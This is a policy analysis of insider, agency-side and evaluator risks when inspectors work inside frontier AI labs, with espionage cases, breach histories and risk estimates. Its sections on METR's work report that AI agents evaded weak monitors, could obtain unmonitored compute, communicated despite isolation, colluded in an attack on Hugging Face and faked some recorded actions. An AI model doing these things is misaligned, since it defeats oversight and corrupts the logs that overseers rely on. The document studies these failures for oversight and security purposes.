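In the clearest case of spying through an inspectorate, a government that supplied staff and equipment spied as a matter of policy, without bribery or coercion. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) searched Iraq for banned weapons, with legal access to almost any site and remote cameras at many of them. In March 1999, Barton Gellman reported in The Washington Post that American intelligence had used the camera system for three years to eavesdrop on Iraqi military communications. Technicians had hidden antennas in the equipment that relayed the camera signals, without UNSCOM's knowledge.

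Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying, but the press reported the details only after the inspectors left the country in December 1998. Nobody appears to have faced charges. UNSCOM never returned, and a year later the Security Council replaced it with a body whose inspectors were UN employees instead of staff lent by governments.

UNSCOM suggests that labs have reason to care who sends the inspectors. Background checks don't help if the agency running them is also the one that wants the secrets. An American lab may worry little about this with American inspectors, since its government has other ways to demand information. It would have good reason to worry under an international agreement that let foreign officials inside. The chance that an inspector had been recruited as a spy could be close to 100% if a foreign intelligence service had chosen that inspector.

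Charles Eccleston worked for the US Department of Energy and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission until he left or was dismissed in 2010. In 2013 he walked into a foreign embassy in Manila and offered to sell a list of more than 5,000 email accounts of US government employees for $18,800, according to the Justice Department. He wanted money and apparently resented losing his job. FBI agents posing as foreign officials bought a list of about 1,200 addresses, many or all of which were public.

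Eccleston then offered to help infect government computers. In January 2015 he sent about 80 Energy Department employees an invitation to a nuclear conference with a link that he believed carried a virus. The FBI had supplied the link, which was harmless. He pleaded guilty in 2016 to attempting to damage protected computers and received an 18-month prison sentence. He no longer had access and had little of value to sell, but he still knew what kind of invitation a nuclear engineer would open. A former lab inspector would know what kind an AI researcher would open.

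John Rogers was a senior adviser on international finance at the US Federal Reserve, with access to confidential information on monetary policy, but he was not a bank supervisor. According to the Department of Justice's *Former Adviser to Federal Reserve Board of Governors Sentenced to Federal Prison Term*, he met a Chinese intelligence operative at a conference in 2017 and later passed him information in hotel rooms in China, under cover of teaching classes. Prosecutors say he removed confidentiality markings from documents before emailing them to himself. They say he received university posts, money and help with his new wife in return for the information. American Banker's *Former Federal Reserve advisor indicted for economic espionage* reports an alleged payment of about $450,000 for a part-time professorship.

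The Federal Reserve's inspector general questioned Rogers in February 2020, and he denied having shared restricted information outside the Board. He stayed at the Board until 2021 and was not arrested until January 2025. *Ex-Fed Adviser Found Not Guilty of Stealing Data for China* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reports that a jury acquitted him in February 2026 of conspiring to steal confidential information. The jury did convict him of making a false statement, and a judge sentenced him in July 2026 to 38 months in prison. The verdict implies that jurors did not believe his denial, but it did not establish the espionage that prosecutors alleged. If the prosecutors' account is right, flattery, money and a plausible academic invitation turned a respected, long-serving official into a source. AI evaluators could be approached the same way, since they also receive many conference invitations.

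The three cases suggest that recruitment is a real risk and that an official's knowledge remains useful after their access ends. But none involves a resident inspector who sold a company's secrets to a foreign service, which is what labs have most reason to fear, and no one in these cases stole a closely guarded file too large to email.

### A range for relative insider risk

The table combines the three factors for three ways of running an inspection. Each figure compares an inspector with an average employee who has access to the weights. The recruitment figures follow from Herbig's data and the assumption that foreign services approach an inspector five times as often as an employee, while the other figures are judgements.

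| Arrangement | Recruitment | Reach | Undetected removal | Relative insider risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries models and reads documents on the lab's machines | 2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Same access and monitoring as a researcher who can copy weights | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Wider access than most researchers, with devices the lab can't search | 3 | 1.5 | 2 | 9 |

The highest figure is 90 times the lowest, and most of the difference comes from access and monitoring. Even a lab that expects spies to pursue inspectors relentlessly can keep the added risk low by denying the inspectors access to the weights. The reach of 0.1 in the first row allows for inspectors who help a recruited engineer or tell a spy about weak points. That value would be too low for an inspector who spends months studying the lab's defences.

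Suppose that insiders account for 3 percentage points of a lab's yearly theft risk and that 200 people can copy the weights. The average person with access then contributes 0.015 points. An inspector would add about 0.0015 points a year under the first arrangement (roughly one chance in 67,000), 0.03 under the second (one in 3,300) and 0.14 under the third (one in 740). The rate assumed for employees is about 400 times the rate of known spying among cleared Americans, so all three figures should be much lower if lab staff resemble that group.

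The average risk per person can mislead if an intelligence service is patient. A service that has studied all 200 people will approach the one most likely to say yes, so adding an inspector of ordinary honesty and ordinary debts would hardly improve its chances. The risk rises mainly when an inspector is easier to recruit than anyone already there, so the most recruitable member of an inspection team matters more than the team's size.

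### Know-how that travels between labs

Inspectors can also harm a lab without any spy being involved. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who review several developers could carry tacit knowledge from one to the next. Tacit knowledge is the practical understanding that people pick up from experience and rarely write down. An evaluator might, without noticing, react with less surprise to one research plan than to another, and an attentive researcher could infer which approach had worked elsewhere.

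Leaks of ideas that inspectors remember should not count towards the risk of weight theft. The most likely beneficiary is a rival lab, often in the same country, which gains an idea but still has to train its own model. Such leaks can also happen without bad intent, so they are probably much more common than spying and much harder to prove. In Herbig's data, 10 of the 62 offenders without clearances relied on what they remembered from earlier access, which gives some idea of how well people retain secrets.

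How much harm a leak does depends on how far ahead the leading lab is and whether its lead rests on ideas or computing power. One careless remark could do a lot of harm to a lab with a trick that halves the cost of training, but little if rivals already know the method and lack only the chips. A spy could also pass know-how to a hostile state, which would speed up that state's own research without giving it a finished model.

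Some of the knowledge inspectors carry between labs improves security. An inspector who has seen one lab stop a certain kind of attack can recommend the same defence to another. Limiting each inspector to a single company would prevent this sharing as well as the leaks. A cooling-off period before an inspector joins a competitor is a narrower remedy, because it still lets working inspectors compare labs.

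## What could leak through the inspectors' own agency?

The agency that employs the inspectors can leak what they learn, even if no inspector is a spy. Agency-side risk is the added risk of theft from what the agency stores, transmits or can access remotely. It depends little on the number of inspectors, because two inspectors can file the same damaging reports as twenty. If the inspectors cannot access the model weights, the agency's files may well be a greater danger than the inspectors themselves.

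The best evidence comes from government agencies that oversee banks and chemical plants or vet federal staff. Private evaluators inside AI labs have too short a record to provide much evidence, although a dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 shows how sharing information with them can go wrong.

### What an agency might hold

An agency that examined a lab's security would keep reports on the lab's weaknesses, including some the lab had not yet fixed. To make sense of the reports, its staff would probably need network diagrams and lists of people who can approve access. They might have logins to some of the lab's systems. The agency would also have personnel files on its own inspectors. If it oversaw five labs, one intrusion into the agency could yield material on all five.

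A breach could lead directly to the loss of weights only if the agency had a copy of them or a working login to a system that held them. The key that attackers stole from METR, for example, gave access only to public models. But the terms of access can be vague about whether evaluators get the weights themselves. OpenAI's announcement of its evaluation programme, which Mowshowitz quotes, lists model checkpoints (weights saved at some point in training) among the resources that evaluators may receive. An evaluator who can only send questions to a checkpoint poses far less risk than one whose employer has the file. METR's part of the agreement refers to sampling checkpoints, which suggests the safer kind of access.

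A more likely harm is a leak of information that helps with a later theft. A report on a software flaw is useless once the lab fixes the flaw, while a network diagram may help an intruder for years. The evaluator may not know which of its files are still dangerous. In July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents, and METR reported vulnerabilities in the version it examined. OpenAI replied that it had patched those affecting the system in use, but METR had not checked this, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026).

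Each recipient of an inspector's report is one more place from which a hacker could steal it. Charnock and colleagues recommend that embedded evaluators publish detailed reports at least every quarter, including any recommendations that the lab has not yet acted on. The lab could redact sensitive details, but someone has to write the full version first. Charnock and colleagues also want serious concerns to go to the lab's board and, if that fails, to a government body. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a small version of this, in which the nonprofit evaluator will send its unredacted findings to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

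Commercial secrets are the third kind of loss. An agency's notes on a training method or an unreleased product could help a rival but, like the ideas that inspectors remember, they do not count towards the risk of weight theft. Leaks about a model's safeguards do not count either, though they can be serious. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who test safeguards learn ways around them that would help an attacker. Someone who obtained the evaluators' notes could misuse the model through an ordinary account without needing to steal it.

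### Three breaches of government agencies

The closest precedent is a breach at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the US regulator that tends to station examiners permanently at large banks. In April 2025 the OCC (2025) told Congress that an intruder had read the emails of some of its executives and employees. The emails and attachments included highly sensitive information on banks' financial condition, which the agency used in its examinations.

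The intruder had taken over an account with administrator privileges. It was a service account, the kind that software normally uses rather than a person. Microsoft noticed the intrusion on 11 February 2025, and the OCC cut off the intruder the next day. Reports differ on how long the intrusion had lasted. According to a Bloomberg report cited by Tech Monitor, the attackers had been watching emails for about 20 months, since June 2023. The law firm WBK's *OCC Reports Major Cybersecurity Breach to Congress* gives a start date of May 2024, or a duration of about nine months. Both put the number of emails at roughly 150,000.

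In a letter to bank chief executives that month, the OCC (2025) confirmed that the intruder had reached supervisory information that banks had provided, and promised to tell each affected bank. Outside investigators found no sign that the intruder had moved beyond the email system. Nobody appears to have publicly traced a later attack on a bank to the stolen emails, but a bank would have trouble recognising that an attack had drawn on them. The breach also damaged supervision. Bloomberg reported that JPMorgan Chase and BNY responded by sharing less with the agency electronically. The weak point was the agency's own mailboxes, where sensitive material from many banks had accumulated. There is no suggestion that the examiners stationed at the banks did anything wrong.

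The second breach was at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which advises the rest of the US government on defending its networks. CISA ran the Chemical Security Assessment Tool, an online system where chemical plants at risk of terrorist attack submitted details of their security. Between 23 and 26 January 2024, an intruder got into the system through a remote-access device made by Ivanti. On 19 January, CISA had ordered other agencies to protect themselves against flaws in the same product.

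According to CISA's notice, the intruder could have reached plants' assessments of their own vulnerabilities, site security plans, user accounts, and personal details of people whom the plants had submitted for checks against terrorist watch lists. CISA found no evidence that the intruder had copied any of it, and said that encryption protected the data. No harm to a plant or a vetted person is publicly known. But the law authorising the inspections had lapsed in July 2023, so CISA was still storing security plans for plants it no longer had the power to inspect.

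The breach of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), disclosed in 2015, was far larger. OPM did not inspect companies, but it kept the files from background checks on people who needed security clearances. By OPM's official count, intruders stole the background-check records of 21.5 million people, including 1.8 million spouses, partners and others who were not applicants themselves. The intruders also took 5.6 million sets of fingerprints and, in a related theft, the personnel records of 4.2 million current and former federal employees.

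A House of Representatives committee later found that an intruder whom OPM discovered in March 2014 had taken manuals and other documents about its computer systems. OPM watched this intruder for two months before expelling them, but by then another had entered with a contractor's login. The second intruder took the background files that summer and the fingerprints the following March, and OPM did not discover the intrusion until April 2015. The committee thought the two intrusions were probably connected. If so, the case shows how documents that look harmless can help intruders commit a much more serious theft.

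US officials suspected China of the theft. The Washington Post reported that the CIA withdrew some officers from the embassy in Beijing as a precaution, because comparing the stolen files with the embassy's staff list could have exposed them. There seems to be no public case of a spy recruited with the help of the files, though neither side would have much reason to reveal one.

The OPM breach complicates the case for vetting. A clearance form lists debts, foreign relatives, past drug use and some mental health treatment, which is much of what an intelligence recruiter would want to know. A government inspector at an AI lab would normally have such a file. Background checks reduce the chance that an agency hires someone easy to recruit, but if the records are stolen, everyone who passed becomes easier to approach. Another agency now runs most federal background checks, but it collects much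 the same information.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

The intruders in all three breaches had no permission to see anything, whereas the disagreement at OpenAI is over what employees had permission to share. Around the end of September 2026, the company dismissed three members of its safety team: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of how its models broke into Hugging Face. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate the incident independently.

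OpenAI first said that the three researchers had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures. After they published a letter on 8 October, the company replied that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). Chan's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company denied firing them for raising safety concerns or speaking out, and said that its work requires a high degree of trust. OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, and did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident. It has not said publicly what the information was or who received it.

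The three researchers deny wrongdoing, and each describes a different reason for the dismissal. Korbak says OpenAI told him orally that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, which he considers to have been his job. Wang says the company accused her of opening an executive's email. She says OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and the IT department never acted on her request to remove it. Balesni was working with other companies on keeping AI models possible to monitor and, according to the letter, had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. All three also deny leaking concerns about the monitoring of OpenAI's Astra model to the news site The Information.

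Press reports add some details but don't settle the matter. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. Such information could help someone plan a theft, though an evaluator may also need it to judge whether a lab can contain its own AI agents. According to EconoTimes' summary of a Wall Street Journal report from 22 October, OpenAI's security staff asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to talk with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. OpenAI regarded Signal as an unapproved channel but said its use was not the only reason for the dismissals.

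Outsiders can't tell from this whether the researchers broke a clear rule or did their jobs under an unclear one. Nobody has publicly accused them of working for a spy or a competitor, and there is no sign that weights were involved. Even so, the case shows how sharing with outside evaluators can create a security risk when staff and management disagree about what is allowed. Details of a lab's infrastructure may end up on personal phones that the lab does not protect. If the messages then disappear, the lab cannot establish what left. Its investigators also lose time to investigating well-meaning colleagues when they could have been looking for a thief.

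The opposite failure is that employees stop talking to evaluators. In their letter, the researchers warned that the dismissals were making colleagues afraid to speak up, and that OpenAI might use them to justify giving outside auditors less access. Under the terms OpenAI announced in November, Apollo Research, one of the four evaluating organisations, must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee not on an approved list, according to NPR. OpenAI says evaluators can ask to speak to others. An approved list makes leaks less likely and easier to trace, but it also makes it harder for an engineer who knows about a weakness to tell an evaluator in confidence.

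An employee who talks to inspectors would be in a different legal position if those inspectors worked for the government. Nolan quotes Charlie Bullock, a policy researcher at the institute LawAI, who explains that California law generally protects whistleblowers who go to the government, law enforcement or someone within their company, but does not protect those who go to private third parties or the press. An engineer who reported a security flaw to an official might therefore be protected, while one who reported it to METR would not be. That could bring more weaknesses to light, but it would also give the lab less control over what reached the agency's files.

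### Are agencies more likely to leak than labs?

Supporters of inspection can fairly reply that labs and their suppliers lose information too. For instance, Cathedral's AI agents reached internal messages at Anthropic through a supplier's software. A lab's own list of unfixed flaws is also at least as useful to a thief as an inspector's copy. The three government breaches can't show that agencies protect information worse than labs do, because they were selected for being breaches. A fair comparison would also include agencies that hold similar files and have never lost them.

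The comparison would also have to account for differences in disclosure. US law requires federal agencies to notify Congress of major breaches, as the OCC did, but an AI lab that lost a network diagram might have no duty to tell anyone. The comparison would also need to cover the same kind of information and equally capable attackers over the same number of years. No such study appears to exist.

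How much the agency's copy of a document adds to the risk of a leak depends on how well the lab protects its own. Suppose a lab has a 20% chance of losing a certain report in a given year, and the agency independently has a 10% chance. The chance that at least one copy leaks is then 28%, so sharing the report makes a leak 1.4 times as likely. If the lab has only a 2% chance of losing it, sharing raises the total to about 12%, which is about six times as high. A well-defended lab therefore has much better reason to complain about an agency's security than a badly defended one.

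### A range for agency-side risk

We can estimate the risk from the agency by multiplying the yearly chance of a serious breach there by the chance that the breach exposes useful material about the lab, and then by the resulting rise in the chance that someone steals the weights. The table uses a 10% yearly chance of a serious breach, the same as the working figure for theft from a leading lab, because the same intelligence services would be interested in both. All the figures are judgements.

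| What the agency holds or can reach | Breach per year | Exposes lab material | Rise in theft risk | Agency-side risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General conclusions only | 10% | 20% | 0.5 points | 0.01 points |
| Detailed reports on unfixed weaknesses | 10% | 50% | 5 points | 0.25 points |
| Working logins to systems that hold weights | 10% | 50% | 30 points | 1.5 points |

By the earlier estimate, six inspectors who only query models and read documents on the lab's machines would together add about 0.009 points a year because they might be recruited. An agency that keeps detailed reports would add nearly 30 times as much, even if all six were perfectly loyal. Keeping those reports on the lab's machines would bring the agency closer to the first row.

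The 5-point rise in the middle row is the least certain figure. It would be too high if the lab fixed most weaknesses within days, since the stolen reports would soon be out of date, and too low if the agency also stored years of diagrams and interview notes. The figures are for a single lab. An agency that kept detailed reports on five labs would add 0.25 points to the risk at each, and a single breach could endanger all five in the same year.

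## What security weaknesses could inspectors find at a lab, and could they get them fixed?

A capable outsider with good access can probably find real weaknesses in a frontier lab within weeks. It is less certain that the lab would fix them, because the evaluators now inside labs cannot order repairs and few have stayed long enough to check them. The direct evidence comes from private evaluators rather than government inspectors, and it concerns how labs oversee their own AI agents. There seems to be no public account of an embedded evaluator examining how a lab protects its weights.

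An inspection lowers the risk of theft only if the inspector sees the real system, finds a weakness in it, gets the company to act and checks that the repair works. Otherwise the risk stays the same, or rises slightly if the only result is a written description of an unfixed flaw.

### Why a lab may spend too little on security

Inspectors could add something because a lab has reason to leave some weaknesses unfixed even when they are worth fixing. The lab bears all the expense and research delays of its security, but only part of the harm from a theft. After a theft, it still has its own copy of the weights and can keep selling access to the model. Much of the harm falls on people the thief uses the model to attack, and on countries that wanted to keep the model from a rival.

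Suppose a lab could cut its yearly theft risk by 2 percentage points with a measure that costs $50 million a year, including the cost of delays. If a theft would cost the lab $1 billion, the measure would save the lab an average of $20 million a year, so the lab would lose money by adopting it. If a theft would also do $10 billion of harm to others, the total saving would be $220 million a year, more than four times the cost. These figures are invented, but a lab has the same financial reason to reject any measure that costs more than it saves the lab, even when the total saving is greater than the cost.

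Delay may matter more to a lab than money. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, cite an estimate that major model releases come about every 110 days. A security project that delayed a release by a month would use more than a quarter of that time. They also warn that racing between companies can reduce investment in safety. A lab that restricts its researchers may fall behind rivals that do not.

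Customers can't easily correct this, because they can compare price and performance but not how many people can copy the weights. Managers inside a lab have a similar problem, since they hear the same day from a researcher who loses access to something but don't see the thefts that restricting access prevents.

Labs have strong reasons of their own to prevent theft. Investors value a leading lab largely for its lead, and a public theft could drive away customers. Security failures can also be expensive. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI reported that the Hugging Face incident temporarily slowed its model development and caused great cost and delay to its research. Labs are therefore unlikely to neglect cheap protections against ordinary criminals. They are more likely to underspend on defences against states, because those defences cost the most and stop the thefts least likely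 to become public.

### An example: too many people can copy the weights

Suppose 200 people at a lab can copy its model weights, and 80 of them no longer need to. Some have changed teams, and others needed access for a project that has ended. Nobody broke a rule, but the permissions had no expiry date and no manager was responsible for how many people had access.

An inspector has to see the live permissions to notice this. The company's written policy may state that only people who need access have it, and the executive who shows it to the inspector may believe it. Charnock and colleagues include weight storage and access controls among the systems that evaluators could examine, but their paper focuses on the risks of labs' internal use of AI and leaves weight security for later work. An inspector who gets only a summary, or whose terms exclude the storage system, will probably miss the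 problem. Talking to staff can help because they sometimes tell an on-site reviewer about concerns they have not raised with management, though they may also become more guarded when an inspector is in the room.

The inspector would then compare the list with people's current jobs and with records of who has used the access recently. The inspector wouldn't need permission to open the weights, but would need to ask about people who aren't on the list, such as administrators who could add themselves to it. Gomez and colleagues judge that ordinary IT and security auditing skills transfer well to controls of this kind. Labs have mostly invited evaluators who specialise in how AI models behave, and those evaluators may not be the best people for this job.

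Research managers may object to the cuts because some of the 80 still use the weights once or twice a year. The lab might remove 30 uncontroversial names and promise to review the rest. A better compromise would be to give occasional users access for a few days when they need it, but someone would have to build and run a system for this.

Finally, the inspector has to check that the change worked, for example by asking a few people removed from the list to try to open the file while a member of the security team watches. The list could also grow again for the same reasons it grew before. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks, though permissions usually change more slowly than models do.

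By the earlier estimate, insiders account for 3 percentage points of a 10% yearly theft risk. If the 80 people are as risky as the average person with access, removing their access cuts the theft risk by 1.2 points. The security gain, meaning the fraction of baseline theft risk that inspectors remove, would then be 12%. The gain could be lower, because a patient spy may already have targeted one of the 120 people who still have access. It could also be higher, because remote intruders would have fewer logins to steal.

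The lab gets the whole 1.2 points only if every step succeeds. The table compares a short visit on the lab's terms with lasting access backed by legal power. All the percentages are judgements, and each assumes the steps above it succeeded.

| What has to happen | Short visit on the lab's terms | Lasting access and legal power |
|---|---|---|
| The inspector sees the live permissions | 40% | 90% |
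| The inspector notices the excess | 60% | 80% |
| The lab removes the 80 people | 50% | 90% |
| The change lasts | 50% | 90% |
| The lab would not have done it anyway | 70% | 70% |
| Chance of all five | 4% | 41% |
| Average fall in yearly theft risk | 0.05 points | 0.5 points |

The short visit has a reasonable chance of succeeding at each step, but only about a 1 in 24 chance of succeeding at all of them. Finding more weaknesses would raise both totals, though the gains would overlap where two repairs block the same thief.

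### Three weeks at Anthropic

In March 2026, METR sent one evaluator, David Rein, to Anthropic for three weeks (METR 2026). He was there to red-team, or test by attacking, some of the systems that monitor and restrict the AI agents Anthropic uses internally. The exercise tested whether the company would notice if an agent began to work against it, not whether a person could steal the model weights. Anthropic gave Rein substantial access to the relevant systems and made staff available throughout.

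Rein found several vulnerabilities that were new to the company. Monitoring did not cover all the activity it should have, and the monitoring models were easy to fool. In some circumstances, an agent could have obtained a small amount of unmonitored computing power. Rein suspected that the monitoring system had at least 5 to 20 basic flaws, but still expected it to catch some attacks by a badly misbehaving model within days or weeks. METR concluded that none of the findings severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's published assessment of sabotage risk.

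Anthropic fixed one flaw within 24 hours of its discovery and had patched some of the others by the time METR announced the exercise. Rein expected security work already in progress to close one of the more serious gaps, so that fix wouldn't be due entirely to the inspection. METR did not say how many flaws remained open or describe any retest of the patches. It gave Anthropic a 26-page report and shared only a redacted version with some of its own staff, which limited what a thief could steal from METR. METR published more detailed findings in May.

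Deep access helped reveal some of the flaws. Rein considered many of them easy to guess, but others would have been very hard to find without technical knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. An outsider who could only send questions to a finished model would have missed those.

Anthropic's own models could not have replaced Rein at the time. In one test, models sorted 32 ideas for getting around the company's controls into good and bad. The best model got 59% right, little better than guessing, while a human researcher got about 90% right on a sample of 12. Models have improved a great deal since March, so a lab may now be able to find more of these flaws without outside help, and an attacker with a good model could find more of them too.

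The exercise is somewhat relevant to theft because a spy who hijacked an agent would also benefit from gaps in monitoring. But it did not cover who could copy the weights or how easily a thief could move them out of the building. It supports the claim that one skilled outsider can find weaknesses a well-resourced company has missed, but it is weaker evidence of how much such findings would reduce theft.

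### Six days at OpenAI

The second assessment investigated how OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was under contract to METR, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August 2026. Like the assessment at Anthropic, this one examined the conduct of AI agents, not the protection of weights.

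METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), mostly about which models took part, what they did and why. OpenAI set the dates under investigation, 26 June to 13 July. The questions did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach or the planned repairs. EconoTimes has described this work as a three-week test of OpenAI's monitoring system, but the investigation was narrower than that.

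OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. The investigators also spoke in some depth with nine researchers. The investigators took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis. They could not question the main model involved, which OpenAI had shut down and encrypted, and they had to request each dataset because they could not search the company's systems themselves. When they pointed out that the records were incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and provided a fuller set.

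They found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had found a way to communicate, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. In roughly 7% of the records, agents had faked some of their recorded actions, though only on a small scale. This also matters for inspecting weight security, because an inspector who relies on access logs needs to know who or what can alter them.

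The topics excluded from the investigation would have been the most useful for assessing security against theft. OpenAI disclosed that agents compromised more of its own infrastructure after 13 July, but the investigators did not examine that period and could not report what the company had fixed. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, checked key findings and helped identify changes to its technology and procedures, and it credits METR and Redwood with informing its analysis. The public therefore has to rely on OpenAI's account of the repairs, without an independent test of them.

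The investigators also knew that a damaging report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. They acknowledged that this affected their judgement calls during drafting and redaction, but stood by their conclusions. Still, a private evaluator who depends on being invited back has a reason to be gentle that an inspector with a legal right of entry does not.

### What could make a lab act?

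Some repairs need no outside pressure. Anthropic, for example, had good reason to fix a simple flaw within a day of hearing about it. Outside pressure matters when a repair is expensive or annoys researchers, as the cut from 200 people to 120 would.

An evaluator can press a company to fix a problem by threatening to publish the findings. Charnock and colleagues recommend that the company also publish a reply, stating which recommendations it will adopt and later reporting its progress. Publication could work well for a broken promise about testing models, but it is awkward for weight security because a precise description of an open flaw would help a thief, while a vague one would leave readers unable to judge how serious the problem is. The company may also control the redactions, as Anthropic did with METR's October report. One solution would be to publish how many serious flaws remain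 open and for how long, without describing them.

Publication can also discourage companies from taking part. Charnock and colleagues point out that voluntary assessments expose willing companies to embarrassment and legal risk while sparing those that refuse. They cite a federal court order requiring Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on its data breach. A company's lawyers may conclude that it is safer not to have a report written at all.

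Inspectors can give the board, or another oversight body such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, details that they can't make public. Charnock and colleagues also propose making a senior employee formally accountable for the company's response. Going to the board is most useful when managers have put off a repair without telling the directors. It helps less if the directors also think the repair costs more than it is worth to the company. A lab's own auditors could raise the same concerns, since they normally report to the board. Gomez and colleagues note that in-house auditors expose fewer secrets to outsiders but face more doubts about their independence.

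Only legal power can change a reluctant lab's financial incentive to fix a weakness. In the earlier example, the measure cost $50 million a year and saved the lab $20 million a year. If refusing it carried an expected penalty of more than $30 million a year, the lab would do better to adopt it. The penalty could be a fine, or the money lost when a supervisor delays a product launch. No private evaluator can impose either. Torchbearer Community, a campaign group, argues in an essay that even trustworthy warnings matter only if someone has to act on them, and that no meaningful rule yet bars a company from using a model because of what an evaluation found.

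Existing law does more to require inspection than repair. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that Illinois's SB 315 will require audits of frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, starting in January 2028. It says the audits will check compliance and only summaries will be made public. An auditor could report that a lab had broken its own security policy, but a lab with a lax policy might pass even if 200 people could copy its weights.

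Legal power could also make labs and their staff less open with inspectors. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials at the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. A lab that expects findings to reach politicians may show inspectors as little as the law allows. Staff may also speak less freely to someone who can penalise their employer. Inspections backed by legal power would therefore need clear limits on who receives the findings.

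Customers and insurers could apply pressure without new penalties. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require audits when they buy AI for sensitive uses such as defence. A lab might cut its access list within a week to keep a large defence contract, even if it had spent months ignoring the same recommendation from an evaluator.

### Access is not evidence

The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) sums up one objection to relying on embedded outsiders. An evaluator may work inside a company but see only what it chooses to show, or lack the skill to interpret it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on company decisions. Apollo is an evaluator and supports embedded evaluation.

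The OpenAI investigation shows that a lot can go wrong even with generous access. The three investigators had so much material that they delegated most of the analysis to AI agents, which made mistakes that the team did not notice for some time. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. The investigators saw no specific case of it lying to them but could not rule it out.

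Evidence about access to weights should be easier to get than evidence about a model's motives, because an inspector can test whether an account opens a file. The inspector should choose which accounts to test, since the company could otherwise offer only those it knows will pass. If 80 of the 200 people with access don't need it, a random check of ten has less than a 1% chance of missing all of them. If only ten people don't need it, the same check has about a 59% chance of missing them all. A small sample can therefore reveal widespread unnecessary access but can't rule out a few cases. Checking all 200 people would take longer but would still be manageable.

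### The cost in security staff's time

Answering an inspector's questions takes up time that security engineers could spend fixing flaws. Charnock and colleagues accept that setting up and supporting an assessment takes time from engineering, security, legal and management staff. Tests on live systems can also set off false alarms or disrupt other people's work.

They reply that much of the preparation is the same as for a new employee, and that the benefit of finding serious weaknesses should far outweigh the burden. Standard contracts and a single company contact would save time, and labs could label inspectors' test traffic so security staff can filter out the alerts it causes. Gomez and colleagues add that audits of access and monitoring usually don't delay a model's release.

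The burden depends heavily on whose time the inspectors use. Suppose six inspectors each take up two hours of staff time a day. That is 12 hours, or the work of one and a half people, which a security department of 100 could easily spare. But if only five engineers understand how the lab stores its weights and all the questions go to them, the inspectors would use up 30% of their time. Giving an inspector an up-to-date access list every quarter would take those engineers a few hours, but writing a new report every week could delay the repairs that the last report recommended.

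## Have on-site inspectors improved security in other industries?

Government inspectors in other industries have usually reduced the harm they look for. In the three studies that best isolate their effect, inspection or closer supervision cut injuries, bad loans or bank failures by roughly 10% to 25%. None of these studies is about theft by spies. The evidence on guarding nuclear plants and defence secrets is more relevant to AI labs, but almost none of it compares similar sites with and without inspectors. It also includes two security failures at nuclear sites where federal staff worked every day.

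An inspector's effect is hard to measure because agencies send inspectors where they expect trouble. Inspected companies may therefore have worse records than others even if every inspection helps. A company's record also tends to improve after an unusually bad year, whether or not anyone inspects it. A convincing study must compare companies whose amount of inspection differed for reasons unrelated to their risk.

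### Random inspections of dangerous workplaces

From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, chose some of its inspections at random from workplaces in dangerous industries. In *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) matched 409 of the inspected workplaces with 409 in the same industry and part of the state that were eligible but not chosen.

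After inspection, the firms had 9.4% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury costs than their matches. The improvement seemed to last at least five years, the longest period the researchers studied. Levine told a congressional subcommittee that they had detected no harm to the firms' survival, sales, employment or credit ratings.

The injury figures came from insurance claims instead of the firms' own logs. Inspectors often make firms keep better logs, so recorded injuries can rise after a visit even when the workplace has become safer. Similarly, if a lab's reported security incidents doubled after inspectors arrived, the reason might be that staff had begun to write them down.

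This is the strongest evidence that inspection itself changes what companies do, but the firms had only 34 employees on average, and many may not have had a safety specialist. A frontier lab with a large security department has less to learn from a visitor. On the other hand, the study measured the effect of a random visit, and a resident inspector would have far more contact with the lab. It also left out any firms that became safer because they feared a visit.

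### Lenders that lost their supervisors

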